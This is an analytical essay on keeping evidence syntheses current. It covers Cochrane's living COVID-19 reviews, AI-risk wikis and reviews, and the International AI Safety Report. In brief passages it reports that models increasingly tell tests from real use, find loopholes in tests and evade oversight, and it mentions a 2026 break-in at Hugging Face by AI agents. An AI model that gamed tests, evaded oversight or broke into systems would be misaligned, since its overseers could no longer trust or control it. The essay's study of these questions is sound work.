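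Many of these reviews may not have needed to be living. Ten of the 23 Cochrane reviews clearly met all three conditions, and none of the non-Cochrane reviews did. The overview relied on what authors had written, so some reviews may have met the conditions without this being stated. In a smaller check of reviews from 2025 and early January 2026, four of five Cochrane reviews met the conditions, as did one of five from elsewhere. That could be an improvement, but ten reviews are too few to be sure.

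De Silva and colleagues interviewed review authors, who gave mixed accounts of how their work was used. One said the reviews were used mostly in the author's own country, where the team had ties to the national COVID-19 guidelines. Another said that national policymakers were largely unaware of the work, and that those who did use the reviews treated them "as just another study". Involving guideline writers from the start may therefore matter more than labelling a review "living", and Cochrane's guidance recommends choosing topics with them.

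### The teams that kept going

The review of e-cigarettes shows that the method can work. It first appeared in 2014 as an ordinary Cochrane review and became a living one in 2020. A team led from the University of Oxford runs it. By the time Butler and colleagues described their experience, they had completed 30 monthly searches and three full updates.

Their searches run automatically at the start of each month. The team screens the results within a week and extracts the data from any new study straight away, whether or not it plans an update. Much of the work is therefore already done when an update becomes necessary, and the team aims to publish each update within three months of the search that triggered it.

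Butler and colleagues compare an update to a train leaving the station. Studies that arrive late usually wait for the next update, because a team that kept adding them would never publish. But the team wrote down in advance which findings would hold up an update, including a change in the direction or certainty of the main result on quitting smoking and a new sign that e-cigarettes cause serious harm. The rules cover only the comparisons and outcomes that matter most to readers.

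Between updates, the team lists new studies in a public spreadsheet, adds them to short briefings for policymakers and discusses them in a monthly podcast. This way, readers can learn about them before Cochrane publishes a new version, and the team can show that it is still working even when the conclusions stay the same.

The team had several things that many of the COVID-19 reviewers lacked or lost. The charity Cancer Research UK paid for the work. A core group of three researchers met every week, and one person managed the publication of updates. The editors had agreed on a process beforehand and heard about each update as soon as the team decided on it. It also helped that interest in e-cigarettes did not collapse as interest in COVID-19 did. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their experience with a single review may not apply elsewhere. Turner co-authored their paper, the 2014 proposal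 and the study of Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews, so much of this evidence comes from people who helped to develop the method.

Australia took a different approach with its living guidelines for the care of people with COVID-19. The guideline team described its methods in a 2021 paper with "weekly updates" in its title. The team sorted trials by treatment and recorded where and when each one appeared and how many people took part. By June 2023 its list included the 119 trials missing from Cochrane's reviews. In a living guideline, authors can change a single recommendation when new evidence arrives, but a Cochrane author who wants to add one important trial has to update and republish the entire review.

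The Pan American Health Organization updated its living review of possible COVID-19 treatments even more times. Natarajan and colleagues report that the review covered 18 treatments and 44 studies in April 2020, and 305 treatments and 924 randomised trials after 48 updates. Like the Australian guidelines, it belonged to an organisation that needed the answers for its own advice. Many of the Cochrane teams, by contrast, depended on researchers who had taken on the work during an emergency and had other jobs to return to.

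Stopping a living review can also be a success. Butler and colleagues mention a review of delayed antibiotic prescriptions, in which doctors ask patients with a cough or sore throat to wait before taking the drug. The reviewers searched for new studies every month from May 2017, and in August 2022 they decided to end living mode because the evidence had become reasonably certain.

### The problem of repeated looks

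Frequent updates create a statistical problem. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level will still find one 5% of the time, because some patients do better or worse by chance. A living review repeats the test whenever new trials arrive, and each repeat is another opportunity for a false positive.

To see how fast the risk grows, imagine that the data arrive in equal batches. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be the standardised results of the batches, each of which varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 if the drug does nothing. After k batches, the test statistic for all the data so far is:

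Zₖ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₖ) / √k

At the 5% level, the reviewers report an effect if Zₖ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The chance that this happens at least once is:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

If five tests used completely separate data, the risk of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The risk is lower in a living review because each test reuses the earlier data, so its result tends to resemble the one before. After five tests, it is still nearly three times the 5% the reviewers intended.

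Reviewers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. With five equal batches, raising the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.41 brings the total risk of a false positive back to 5%, but a real benefit then takes longer to reach the threshold. Natarajan and colleagues list the law of the iterated logarithm, the Shuster method, trial sequential analysis and sequential meta-analysis as proposed methods. The last two also limit the risk of missing a real effect and allow for differences between trials. They cite a survey of 51 methodological studies in which trial sequential analysis was by far the most common method, but no method was best in every situation.

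Elliott and colleagues describe these methods as controversial because they focus on whether an effect exists, whereas most readers want to know how large it is. If reviewers announce an estimate only when a test comes out positive, the estimate may also be biased, since results inflated by chance reach the threshold sooner. Elliott and colleagues suggest Bayesian statistics as an alternative. Reviewers begin with a prior, a statement of how likely different effects are before they see the data. If the prior treats very large effects as unlikely, a few small early trials can't change the estimate much.

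Whether to correct at all may depend on what the review is for. Natarajan and colleagues report one view that a correction is unnecessary if the review is only meant to give the best current estimate. It becomes important when a result will automatically lead to a decision, such as recommending a new treatment or agreeing to pay for a drug. Heron and colleagues add that statistical significance is rarely the only reason for such a decision.

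Cochrane's guidance leaves the core methods of a review largely unchanged in living mode, and its main text calls for none of these corrections. According to the guidance, nobody has established how large a numerical change should trigger an update, so authors and editors have to use their judgement. That avoids relying on a single threshold, but early estimates can still swing widely by chance, so a team that publishes whenever its conclusion seems to change will sometimes publish a change that is due to chance.

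### What carries over to AI risk?

Many questions about AI risk meet the three conditions, but medical reviewers also rely on things the conditions don't mention. The first is a narrow question. A Cochrane author can ask whether a certain drug reduces deaths among hospital patients compared with usual care. The question "How likely are we to lose control of AI?" has no agreed comparison or outcome, and no set of experiments measures that likelihood directly. A team could review only parts of the question, such as whether monitoring detects a particular kind of sabotage.

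The evidence on AI risk is also more varied than the evidence on a drug. Drug trials are usually similar enough for reviewers to combine their results into one estimate. A review of loss of control would have to weigh benchmark scores, attacks on safeguards, accounts of incidents, surveys of experts and theoretical arguments, and no formula can average these. Even results of the same kind may not be suitable for combining. The imaginary weapons filter blocked 95, then 90, then about 50 of every 100 attempts as the attacks changed. Pooling the three results gives about 78%, which isn't the filter's success rate against any of the attacks.

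Medicine's experience with observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments, may therefore be a better guide than its experience with drug trials. Heron and colleagues ran a living review of how many people with COVID-19 never develop symptoms. Databases label randomised trials, which researchers can find with tested filters, but they index observational studies less consistently, so the team had to read far more. Its first search, in March 2020, returned 89 records to screen, and its search in February 2021 returned 4,213. The team brought in 20 volunteers to help.

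The differences between studies' results grew with every update, and Heron and colleagues couldn't explain most of them. In the fifth and sixth versions they replaced the single estimate with two ranges, one covering the middle half of the results and the other covering what a future study might find. An AI review could do the same, which would be more honest than an average but less useful to a minister who wants one number.

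Trial registers are harder to replace. Reviewers can use them to see which trials exist before the results come out, plan for new evidence and notice when a completed trial stays unpublished. AI research has no comparable register of the tests companies run on their own models, so a reviewer can't tell how many tests of a safeguard a company ran but didn't publish. Searching is imperfect even in medicine. Natarajan and colleagues report that when three groups combined their searches for trials of long COVID treatments, only about a quarter of the trials had turned up in all three. Evidence on AI is likely to be harder to find because it is scattered across journals, preprints, company reports and forums.

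AI systems also change, as do some of the products and diseases that medicine studies. Early trials of e-cigarettes tested devices with outdated technology. Butler and colleagues kept those trials but had less confidence in what they showed about current products. The GRADE term for this is indirectness, meaning that a study examined something different from what the reader wants to know about. The team treated the appearance of trials of newer devices as a possible reason to update the review. During the pandemic, new variants of the virus changed how well some antibody treatments worked.

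Reviewers of AI research could borrow this practice by recording which model each study tested and lowering their confidence in the findings when a newer model replaces it. They would have to do this for almost every study, since 97% of the 2026 publications in Gabashvili's sample came out after the tested model had a successor. If reviewers mark nearly all the evidence as indirect, the label no longer helps readers tell strong studies from weak ones. Reviewers would also need to work out which findings carry over from one model to the next, which is itself a research question.

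Because new AI models replace old ones, the risk of a false alarm from repeated testing also grows faster than it does in medicine. A medical reviewer tests a growing pile of data about one drug, while someone who checks each new AI model for a dangerous ability starts again with fresh data. If 20 harmless models each go through one independent test with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A review that reports the alarming result without the number of models that passed would mislead its readers.

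The practical lessons apply more directly to AI. An AI review can have written triggers, a public date for its last search and a plan for ending, whatever kind of evidence it covers. Cochrane's experience also suggests that such a review is likely to go out of date because of slow publication or a halt in updates, even if its team finds new papers quickly. Of the 119 trials missing from the COVID-19 reviews, the teams' searches missed only one that was available at the time. The others appeared while a finished review was waiting for publication or after its team had stopped updating it.

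## Do wikis and living reviews on AI risk stay current?

The best-known wikis and living reviews on AI risk have mostly struggled to stay current, even though their authors can publish a change in minutes. Cochrane's reviews of COVID-19 fell behind partly because finished versions waited months for publication. A project with its own website can avoid that delay, so the age of its evidence depends mainly on how often somebody updates it. Four projects show how often that happens. Nobody has compared them in a controlled study, and they differ in subject, age and funding, so their dates and counts are only suggestive evidence of why a project slows down.

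### A wiki with few recent edits

AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, set up its wiki to record what is known so far about questions that affect decisions on AI. Each page covers one question or one body of evidence and is meant for researchers, philanthropists who fund AI research, and policymakers. AI Impacts says the pages should be "continuously revised in light of outstanding disagreements" and should describe those disagreements openly. The group had always kept such reference pages, and in 2023 it announced that all of them were now on a wiki, which it hoped would make their purpose clearer and the pages easier to use.

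Each page ends with the date of its last change and usually the editor's username, so readers can check how closely practice matches the aim. The pages on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will match humans, have gone a long time without changes. AI Impacts' *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines* was last changed in January 2024, and its *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* in December 2022. In late October 2026, AI Impacts' *Recent Changes* log went back to August 2024 and listed neither page, so nobody had edited them in that time.

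| Page on the AI Impacts wiki | Last change | Time since then, in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early views of AI | 21 September 2022 | 49 months |
| List of analyses of when AI will reach human level | 27 December 2022 | 46 months |
| Portal to the pages on AI timelines | 9 January 2024 | 33 months |
| Predictions of when AI will reach human level | 29 January 2024 | 33 months |
| Will superhuman AI be created? | 16 September 2024 | 25 months |
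| Capabilities of the best AI systems in 2024 | 10 December 2024 | 22 months |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | 29 July 2025 | 15 months |

The list of analyses is older than the 2023 survey, so it omits the survey's finding that researchers shortened their forecast by 13 years. An article that AI Impacts features on the wiki's front page presents evidence that current methods will not lead to human-level AI. It isn't in the log either, so its text is more than two years old, and two years of progress matter a great deal to that question.

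The log has 20 entries. Eleven are from the first half of August 2024, when two people were building a set of pages about arguments that AI threatens human existence, and nine of those are picture files. The only edit by a named person after December 2024 added 123 bytes (about a line of text) to the survey page in July 2025. The three entries from October 2026 are "external edits", the wiki software's label for changes made directly to the files. They removed a page about chess, created one about the energy efficiency of a model aeroplane and left the length of a third unchanged. These edits look more like file maintenance than new research.

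A recent edit date doesn't show that somebody reviewed the whole page. The last change to "Will superhuman AI be created?" added 22 bytes, or three or four words. An old date isn't always a problem, because some pages cover questions whose answers could hold for decades. For example, AI Impacts' timelines portal links to a page on whether the industrial revolution broke sharply with earlier trends.

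So the wiki works as an archive of careful research, much of it from 2024 or earlier. It was probably never continuously revised as a whole, since the busiest period in the log was a burst of work on one topic. Lack of money may have made this worse, as AI Impacts was seeking funds to operate for the rest of the year when it announced the wiki. A newcomer could easily miss this, because AI Impacts' welcome page still describes the wiki as documenting "what is known so far" and has no notice that editing has nearly stopped.

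### Reviews with one responsible author

Coefficient Giving's programme of living literature reviews makes one person responsible for each subject. Authors can consult other experts, but the funder wants one consistent voice and one person's "expert curatorial taste", meaning a feel for which studies deserve attention. It also wants the articles to explain how researchers reached their conclusions, so that outsiders can judge the strength of the evidence.

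The funder looks for authors with a PhD or similar expertise and prefers neglected topics that matter to policymakers. When Clancy invited proposals in 2024, the grants typically paid for a quarter to a third of an author's time. The terms are still the same, and the fund reviews applications twice a year, according to the listing *Abundance and Growth Fund Living Literature Review Grant*.

The funder's definition requires a "continuously updated" collection but sets no interval, so authors make their own rules. In *What is a living literature review?*, Florian Jehn promises to revise his review of research on societal collapse whenever new information changes an earlier conclusion, and asks readers to send in relevant papers. His rule for revisions resembles the triggers in Cochrane's method, but he doesn't commit to Cochrane's monthly search. If an article stays the same for a year, readers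 can't tell whether there was nothing new to add or the author was too busy to update it.

By October 2026 the funder listed 14 reviews, one more than in August, but only one, the AI Accountability Review, was about AI. Its author, Nick Diakopoulos, is a professor at Northwestern University, according to Sidestack's *AI Accountability Review*. It translates research for people who make AI policy, build AI systems or study them. Reletter's *AI Accountability Review*, a newsletter directory entry, listed 15 issues by April 2026 and described the review as weekly. Fifteen weekly issues would take less than four months, so the review was either very new or came out less than weekly. Its place on the funder's list suggests that it is still active, but neither the list nor the directory gives the date of the newest issue.

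The other AI case is harder to trace. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, named Governing with AI, by Justin Bullock, among six reviews in an early grant announcement, but the October 2026 list omits it. The list also omits Some Are Useful, a review of how scientists use AI, which was one of four that Clancy named in August 2024. Either review may have ended, or the funder may have left it out, since the list offers only "some examples". Medical reviewers rarely announced that they had stopped, and readers of this programme's reviews also have to guess whether a review has ended.

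New Things Under the Sun has run for much longer, so it shows how the format works over several years. Clancy emails new articles to subscribers and keeps the current text on a website. Each email preserves the original version of the article, with a link to the latest version and a note that the article will change as the research does. Clancy also sends round-ups of revisions to older articles. He sent seven in 2022, three in 2023, two in 2024 and two in 2025. The last was in May 2025, and no more had followed by June 2026, although Clancy may have revised articles without announcing it.

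In March 2025, Clancy gave one reason for the slowdown in *What's New Under the Sun*, the review's newsletter. Open Philanthropy had started a $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress, and Clancy would lead it until the organisation hired somebody. Clancy expected to write less for the review, probably for a few months. The newest post, from April 2026, estimated the value of a small increase in the speed of progress. It had first appeared on the fund's blog and did not review new research. The new job can't be the whole explanation, because the round-ups had already become less frequent in 2023 and 2024.

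A review like this also gets harder to maintain as it grows, because there are more articles to keep up to date while the author's time stays the same. Suppose an author writes one article a month and needs half a day each year to recheck an old one. After five years there are 60 articles, which take 30 days a year to recheck. That is about half the working time of someone employed quarter-time. An author can avoid this by writing fewer new articles or by no longer updating some old ones, but should tell readers which.

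### What a growing catalogue can't tell

The MIT AI Risk Repository has grown more steadily than the wiki or the reviews, and now lists more than twice as many risks as its first version. Slattery and colleagues built it to give researchers, auditors, companies and governments a common vocabulary, because authors use the same word for different problems, or different words for the same problem.

Slattery and colleagues found their first documents by searching academic databases and applying inclusion rules they had written in advance. They then asked those documents' authors what was missing, and checked the documents' reference lists and later papers that cited them. Since then the team has occasionally added new documents, some of which may have been suggested through its public form.

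For each risk in a document, a coder copies the quotation and page number into the database. The coder then classifies the risk by its cause, with an "other" option where the source is unclear. The coder also assigns it to one of seven domains, such as misinformation or misuse, and where possible to one of 24 subdomains. To build these categories, the team started with the existing classification that fitted best and changed it whenever a risk did not fit. Coders record each risk as the source presents it, "without interpretation".

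That rule keeps the coders' own opinions out of the database, but it also means that an entry shows only that somebody has listed the risk. Entries can rest on very different evidence. Of the nine documents that the MIT AI Risk Repository added in December 2025, one analyzes 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, and another models how catastrophes such as a sudden loss of control might come about. Both kinds of risk become rows in the same table, which doesn't show how likely or severe each one is, or whether it is real.

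The number of entries is also a poor measure of how dangerous AI is. Between August 2024 and spring 2025 the team added 22 documents and about 840 risks, or 38 per document. The next nine documents added 113, or about 13 each. (The team reported "about 200" in its notice, which doesn't fit its totals of 1,612 before and 1,725 after.) The number per document fell because the earlier documents divided their subjects into smaller pieces, not because the danger from AI grew more slowly in 2025.

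The number of entries in the database also doesn't show how many documents discuss a risk. In the version with 1,612 risks, false or misleading information and risks from several AI systems interacting each made up 3% of entries. But 37% of the 65 documents mentioned false information, compared with 5% for interacting systems. That is an average of roughly two entries from each of 24 documents for the first subject, and 16 from each of three documents for the second.

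Percentages from the database can also change because the team adds documents. In the first version, sources attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. By spring 2025 the figures were 41% and 39%, but this did not mean that AI systems had become less responsible for the risks. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* summarized the first pair of figures as "it's the machine's fault", although they describe only how authors had presented the risks.

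The repository is more useful for noticing what one has overlooked. Neil Thompson, one of its authors, told ITPro that it was a "comprehensive checklist" for finding gaps in how organisations respond. The documents covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covered them all. Only 3% mentioned the welfare and rights of AI systems. A company that bases its safety plan on a single document will therefore probably miss whole categories, and it can use the repository to see which. It needs other evidence to decide what to do first, and Slattery and colleagues suggest combining the categories with expert ratings.

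In 2026 the MIT AI Risk Repository team released the AI Risk Navigator. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* explains that readers can choose a subject and see the listed risks, reported incidents and governance documents together. Incidents help show which risks are real, but they can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) set out plans for quarterly updates in 2025, but the team published only two, in April and December. In August 2026 the site's index still listed the December 2025 update as the latest. Besides the Navigator and the journal article, the team had published an update to its map of AI governance documents in April 2026. New products seem to have taken time that might have gone into the original database.

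Some of the documents were not new when the team added them. Of the nine added in December 2025, four were published that year, four in 2024 and one, a British government paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, in 2023. Such delays do less harm to a catalogue than to a forecast, since a category like fraud stays relevant when a new model comes out. They matter more for newly recognised dangers, which readers would most want a checklist to include.

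### Answers from volunteers and paid editors

AISafety.info is a set of linked questions and answers about the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started it for everyone from beginners to people who want to work in the field. At its trial launch in autumn 2023, the site had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft. Small teams of paid editors had written and improved many of them during two three-month fellowships. Volunteers built the website, and others joined weekend events to write more answers.

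Every answer on the site has an edit button that opens its text in Google Docs, where anyone can leave comments and suggest changes. The editors decide what to use, whereas a stranger's edit to Wikipedia can go live without review.

In the launch announcement, the team also asked readers for criticism, starting with factual and logical errors. In one of the first replies, a reader who was not an AI expert pointed out that the introduction for newcomers called AI systems "increasingly capable" without saying what they could do or what kind of systems they were. A specialist, who already knows what the sentence means, could easily have missed the problem. The team agreed to add some text and links. Another reader found the nested questions confusing to navigate, and the team said it had been planning to change how they opened and closed.

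The project's weakness is that nobody is required to recheck old answers. The announcement sets no timetable for doing so, and the plans for more fellowships and events depended on funding and volunteers' free time. A three-month fellowship is well suited to writing 50 new answers but not to checking two years later whether they are still right. The figure of 280 answers dates from the site's launch in 2023, so it doesn't show how many are current now. Many of the questions are conceptual, such as why an AI system might resist being switched off, and those answers should last, but someone needs to recheck the answers that mention what current systems can do.

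### One author or many editors?

When a review has a single author, readers know whose judgement they are relying on. Clancy had written about a preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on how AI affects innovation, which later proved untrustworthy. In May 2025 Clancy apologised for having promoted it and told readers that we now know less about the subject than the paper had seemed to show. Clancy also decided against stricter checks, because the review is meant to publish faster and with less hedging than academics usually do. Some readers will disagree with that decision, but they know who made it and can allow for it when they read the next article.

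Relying on a single author is also the main risk, because "curatorial taste" means that one person decides which studies count. Where the literature is settled, that may affect only emphasis. But experts disagree widely about loss of control, so two honest authors could read the same papers and write reviews that are each consistent but reach opposite conclusions, at least one of them wrong. Consistency helps readers only if they already know which way the author leans.

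Having more people involved can reduce this problem, but it has drawbacks too. Slattery and colleagues limited the influence of personal views by setting rules in advance and recording each risk as its source presented it, so their database doesn't show which risks matter. AI Impacts hoped to write pages that both reach a reasonable view and set out the disagreements. Such pages take more work than a list or one person's opinion, and every new argument can mean rewriting them.

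Sources with several editors have still fallen behind. Ten people wrote the paper on the AI Risk Repository, yet the team completed only half of its planned updates for 2025. The AI Impacts log lists three usernames, none with more than one recorded change after December 2024. Clancy took a new job, and the MIT team built new tools. Both were still working on related subjects, but newer work took priority over updating the old text. This may be a bigger threat than authors losing interest, since funders and readers tend to notice new work more than maintenance.

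The number of editors does matter when somebody leaves. Another volunteer can take over an answer on AISafety.info, and a new researcher can follow the repository's coding rules. A review that readers trust because of its author is much harder to hand over. When an author died, the relativity journal's editors left the review as it was. A funder could reduce the risk by asking each author to name a successor, ideally somebody who has already co-written a few articles. Clancy's format allows co-authors, such as the economist Caroline Fry, who worked with Clancy on a 2025 article about research in developing countries.

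All four projects could also add a second date to each page, showing when somebody last checked it against new evidence. The date of last change doesn't distinguish a page that somebody reread yesterday and found correct from one that nobody has opened for three years. An editor could enter the second date in a few seconds, although the checking itself would still take time, and readers could at least see which pages had not been checked recently.

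## How does the International AI Safety Report keep up?

Unlike most wikis and single-author reviews on AI risk, the International AI Safety Report has a government sponsor, a secretariat and a summit deadline for each edition. These have kept the series going, but they haven't kept its evidence current throughout the year.

### Who has the last word on the text?

The UK government, which started the process after the Bletchley summit, provides operational support. The secretariat consists of staff from the government's AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Montreal AI research institute that Bengio founded. More than 30 people write the text, led by Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl.

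The panel that governments nominate gives "technical feedback only", according to Bengio, and the writers have full discretion over the content. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists can veto changes that don't reflect the science, as Bommasani explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). This is slow, but a government that has gone through every line will find it hard to dispute the summary later. No government has approved the text of the AI report in this way, and according to its disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent governments' views. A minister can cite it as the work of leading scientists, but can't tell another country that its government agreed to the findings.

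The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, no longer has a nominee on the panel. The first report, which the UK government published in January 2025, listed nominees from 30 countries, including an official from the US Department of Commerce. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still listed 30 countries that November. By February 2026 there were 29, Bengio notes, and the country no longer listed was the United States. American academics still help to write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the second edition.

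### Three publications in five months

An interim report came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The full report covers evidence up to 5 December 2024. Between that date and publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had thought was out of reach. Bengio left the chapters unchanged and added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained abilities since the chapters were written. Footnotes in the summary refer to the note.

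By October 2025 a note was no longer enough, because the field was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of two short Key Updates. It covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks. The second, published on 25 November, covered safeguards. *Second key update* (2025), a summary by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists its main findings, which were that 12 companies had published safety frameworks that year and that safeguards against misuse had improved but still failed against sophisticated attacks. The second full edition, by Bengio and over 100 contributors, followed on 3 February 2026, with 220 pages and 1,451 references.

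The first Key Update seems to have had a lighter review than a full edition. Besides its panel and senior advisers, it lists five people who gave support and comments. The second edition lists 30 civil society groups, 18 companies and dozens of informal reviewers. The difference may be reasonable, since a short update on a few subjects probably needs fewer reviewers.

The timing of the updates was less helpful. If editions come out 12 months apart with a publication lag of L months, and a single update on some subject appears x months after an edition, then a reader who arrives at a random moment finds evidence on that subject with an average age of:

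L + (x² + (12 − x)²) / 24

The lag was about two months when each full edition came out. Without an update, it averages 8 months over the year, as in the earlier example of a yearly report. An update halfway through the year lowers the average to 5 months. The capabilities update came after about nine months, which lowers it to 5.75, and the safeguards update came after about ten, which lowers it to 6.3. Both updates helped, but they would have lowered the average more if they had come out in the summer.

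No further edition or Key Update seems to have appeared since February 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, cites the February edition, accessed on 21 October. That edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so by December 2026 its newest evidence was a year old. It predates the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, probably the most important single piece of evidence on loss of control so far.

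### What counts as evidence?

The report does not require its sources to be peer reviewed. The first edition gives the reason, which is that AI is developing too rapidly, and commits the writers to citing only high-quality sources. It then lists six signs of quality:

- The work makes an original contribution.
- It engages thoroughly with earlier research.
- It discusses possible objections in good faith.
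- It describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of methods critically.
- It states its limitations.
- It has been influential among scientists.

The list is a guide to judgement, not a test that a source passes or fails. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called such points "criteria", but the first full edition calls them "indicators", and the introduction to the second edition leaves them out. The writers don't score sources the way medical reviewers do with GRADE, so a reader can't see why they accepted one preprint and passed over another. The last item on the list also works against the report's main purpose. A preprint posted three weeks before the deadline may be the best evidence on a new model, but it can't have influenced anyone yet.

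Many of the report's references carry an asterisk, which seems to mark work from AI companies. In the second edition's opening chapter, a table of examples of general-purpose AI cites 39 sources, and 31 of them (79%) have an asterisk. This is unsurprising, because a company is usually the only source on how its own product works. The first Key Update's discussion of capabilities relies on companies less, with asterisks on 20 of its first 74 references (27%).

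A source with an asterisk isn't necessarily promotional. One of the 20 sources marked this way found that reasoning models can't solve problems above a certain complexity, even with enough computing power. What companies leave out is a bigger problem. Bengio and the other writers point out in the second edition that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

### One passage in two editions

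Both full editions have a short passage on loss of control in the executive summary, the part busy officials are most likely to read.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Hypothetical future scenarios" in which AI operates outside anyone's control | Scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control |
| Could current systems cause it? | No, by "broad consensus" | No, but they are improving in relevant areas |
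| How likely is it in the next several years? | Experts' views range from implausible to likely | No estimate |
| New evidence | Modest progress in abilities such as using computers and evading oversight | Models more often tell tests from real use and find loopholes in tests |

The passage introduces the new evidence with the words "Since the last Report", and a page near the front lists it among the year's main developments. The report does not point out the other changes. The passage no longer includes the word "hypothetical" or the range of expert opinion, although the full chapter still describes the disagreement. An official who read only the 2026 summary would not learn that some experts had thought loss of control likely within several years. To notice these changes, readers would have to compare the two editions, both of which remain available. The relativity journal, by contrast,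 marks the changes when an author makes a small revision.

Changes of measure can also mislead. According to the first Key Update, the best systems could complete software tasks of over two hours with a 50% success rate. Four months later, the second edition's list of developments gave a figure of about half an hour. The later figure is lower because it is for tasks that agents complete "reliably", a stricter standard, not because AI had got worse.

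The International AI Safety Report made its largest change in 2026, when it narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI. It discloses this in a footnote, which lists bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as topics the previous edition also covered.

### For and against one official synthesis

The main benefit of an official report is that it gives people who disagree a shared starting point. China, India, Kenya and the European Union all nominated members of the panel, and this is true of few other documents on AI risk. The report also saves work. A small country's ministry can't read 1,451 sources, and it may not trust a summary by an AI company or a campaign group. Because the report makes no policy recommendations, governments with opposite plans can use it.

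Official wording tends to be cautious, however. The first edition's key findings put progress in the coming months and years at "anything from slow to extremely rapid", which was honest but gave planners very little to work with. The second edition includes four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, with the aim of being more useful.

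Bengio's own language is much stronger than the report's. In September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called uncontrolled AI agents "an unprecedented threat". Part of the difference is due to that summer's events, which came after the second edition. But as chair he also answers for a hundred contributors, so he can't write as freely in the report as he can under his own name. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about that edition, marks where he stops speaking as chair and gives a personal view.

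Work on this scale is also slow. Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, a month after the first came out, and took until July. Bommasani, who helped write both editions, considers the report the best synthesis available for AI policy, but thinks its task can't grow any further because it already takes so many people so many months.

The report also depends on its government sponsors, which decide whether there will be another edition and can lose interest, though nothing suggests that any of them has changed a finding. Bommasani contrasts Vice President Kamala Harris, who told a summit audience in 2023 that the US would address "the full spectrum of AI risk", with her successor JD Vance, who said in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The summits still have informal rules, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat, according to the Oxford Martin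 School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. If a future host doesn't want a report on risks, the writers will lose their deadline and their audience.

### Should a conference look for consensus?

Bommasani's proposal is based on a distinction between synthesis, which can report where experts already agree, and consensus formation, which requires experts to argue until they agree or can say exactly where they differ. Bommasani saw no established body forming consensus on AI policy and suggested that NeurIPS take it on. NeurIPS is the leading AI conference and had over 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024.

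The example to follow is the IPCC, whose authors seek reasoned agreement instead of voting. When they can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges, and they can set out competing interpretations. NeurIPS could begin with small trials: a standing working group, a special track for policy papers, and public debates with a survey of researchers before and after. Bommasani suggests starting with technical questions that laws already depend on. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires some developers to test their models with "state of the art" methods, but researchers haven't agreed which methods qualify. They also disagree about whether the computing power used in training is a good way to decide which models a law should cover.

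Bommasani expects two objections. Some researchers will say that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, but Bommasani points out that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers. Others will say that the field is too divided, since some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and others see it as a normal technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree can still agree on how to measure something.

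That reply works for test methods but much less well for loss of control. Bommasani concedes that the search for consensus has led the IPCC to favour expected outcomes, which can draw attention away from extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, which have an interest in the rules. Bommasani thinks it could manage this as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest, but a conference can't step aside from its sponsors as a reviewer can from a paper. The surveys look like the most useful part of the plan because they would put a number on phrases such as "broad consensus".

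### Newer syntheses from Singapore and the UN

People agree more easily about what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) came out of a meeting in May and was published in July. It had over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Competitors who disagree about how dangerous a model is can still all support research on, for example, tests that work even when the model detects them.

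The document describes itself as a complement to the International AI Safety Report and revises a first version from 2025. A section near the front lists the changes. The new version makes society's ability to withstand accidents and misuse a fourth main area of research, because incidents have shown that prevention alone is not enough. It also has more on models that anyone can download, and a new companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving each agent as few permissions as possible.

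The UN General Assembly established its own scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. It is broader than the International AI Safety Report, with sections on subjects such as health, human rights and child safety. According to Mila, the co-chairs call the UN report a common baseline for governments everywhere, including those of countries that don't develop AI. The next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

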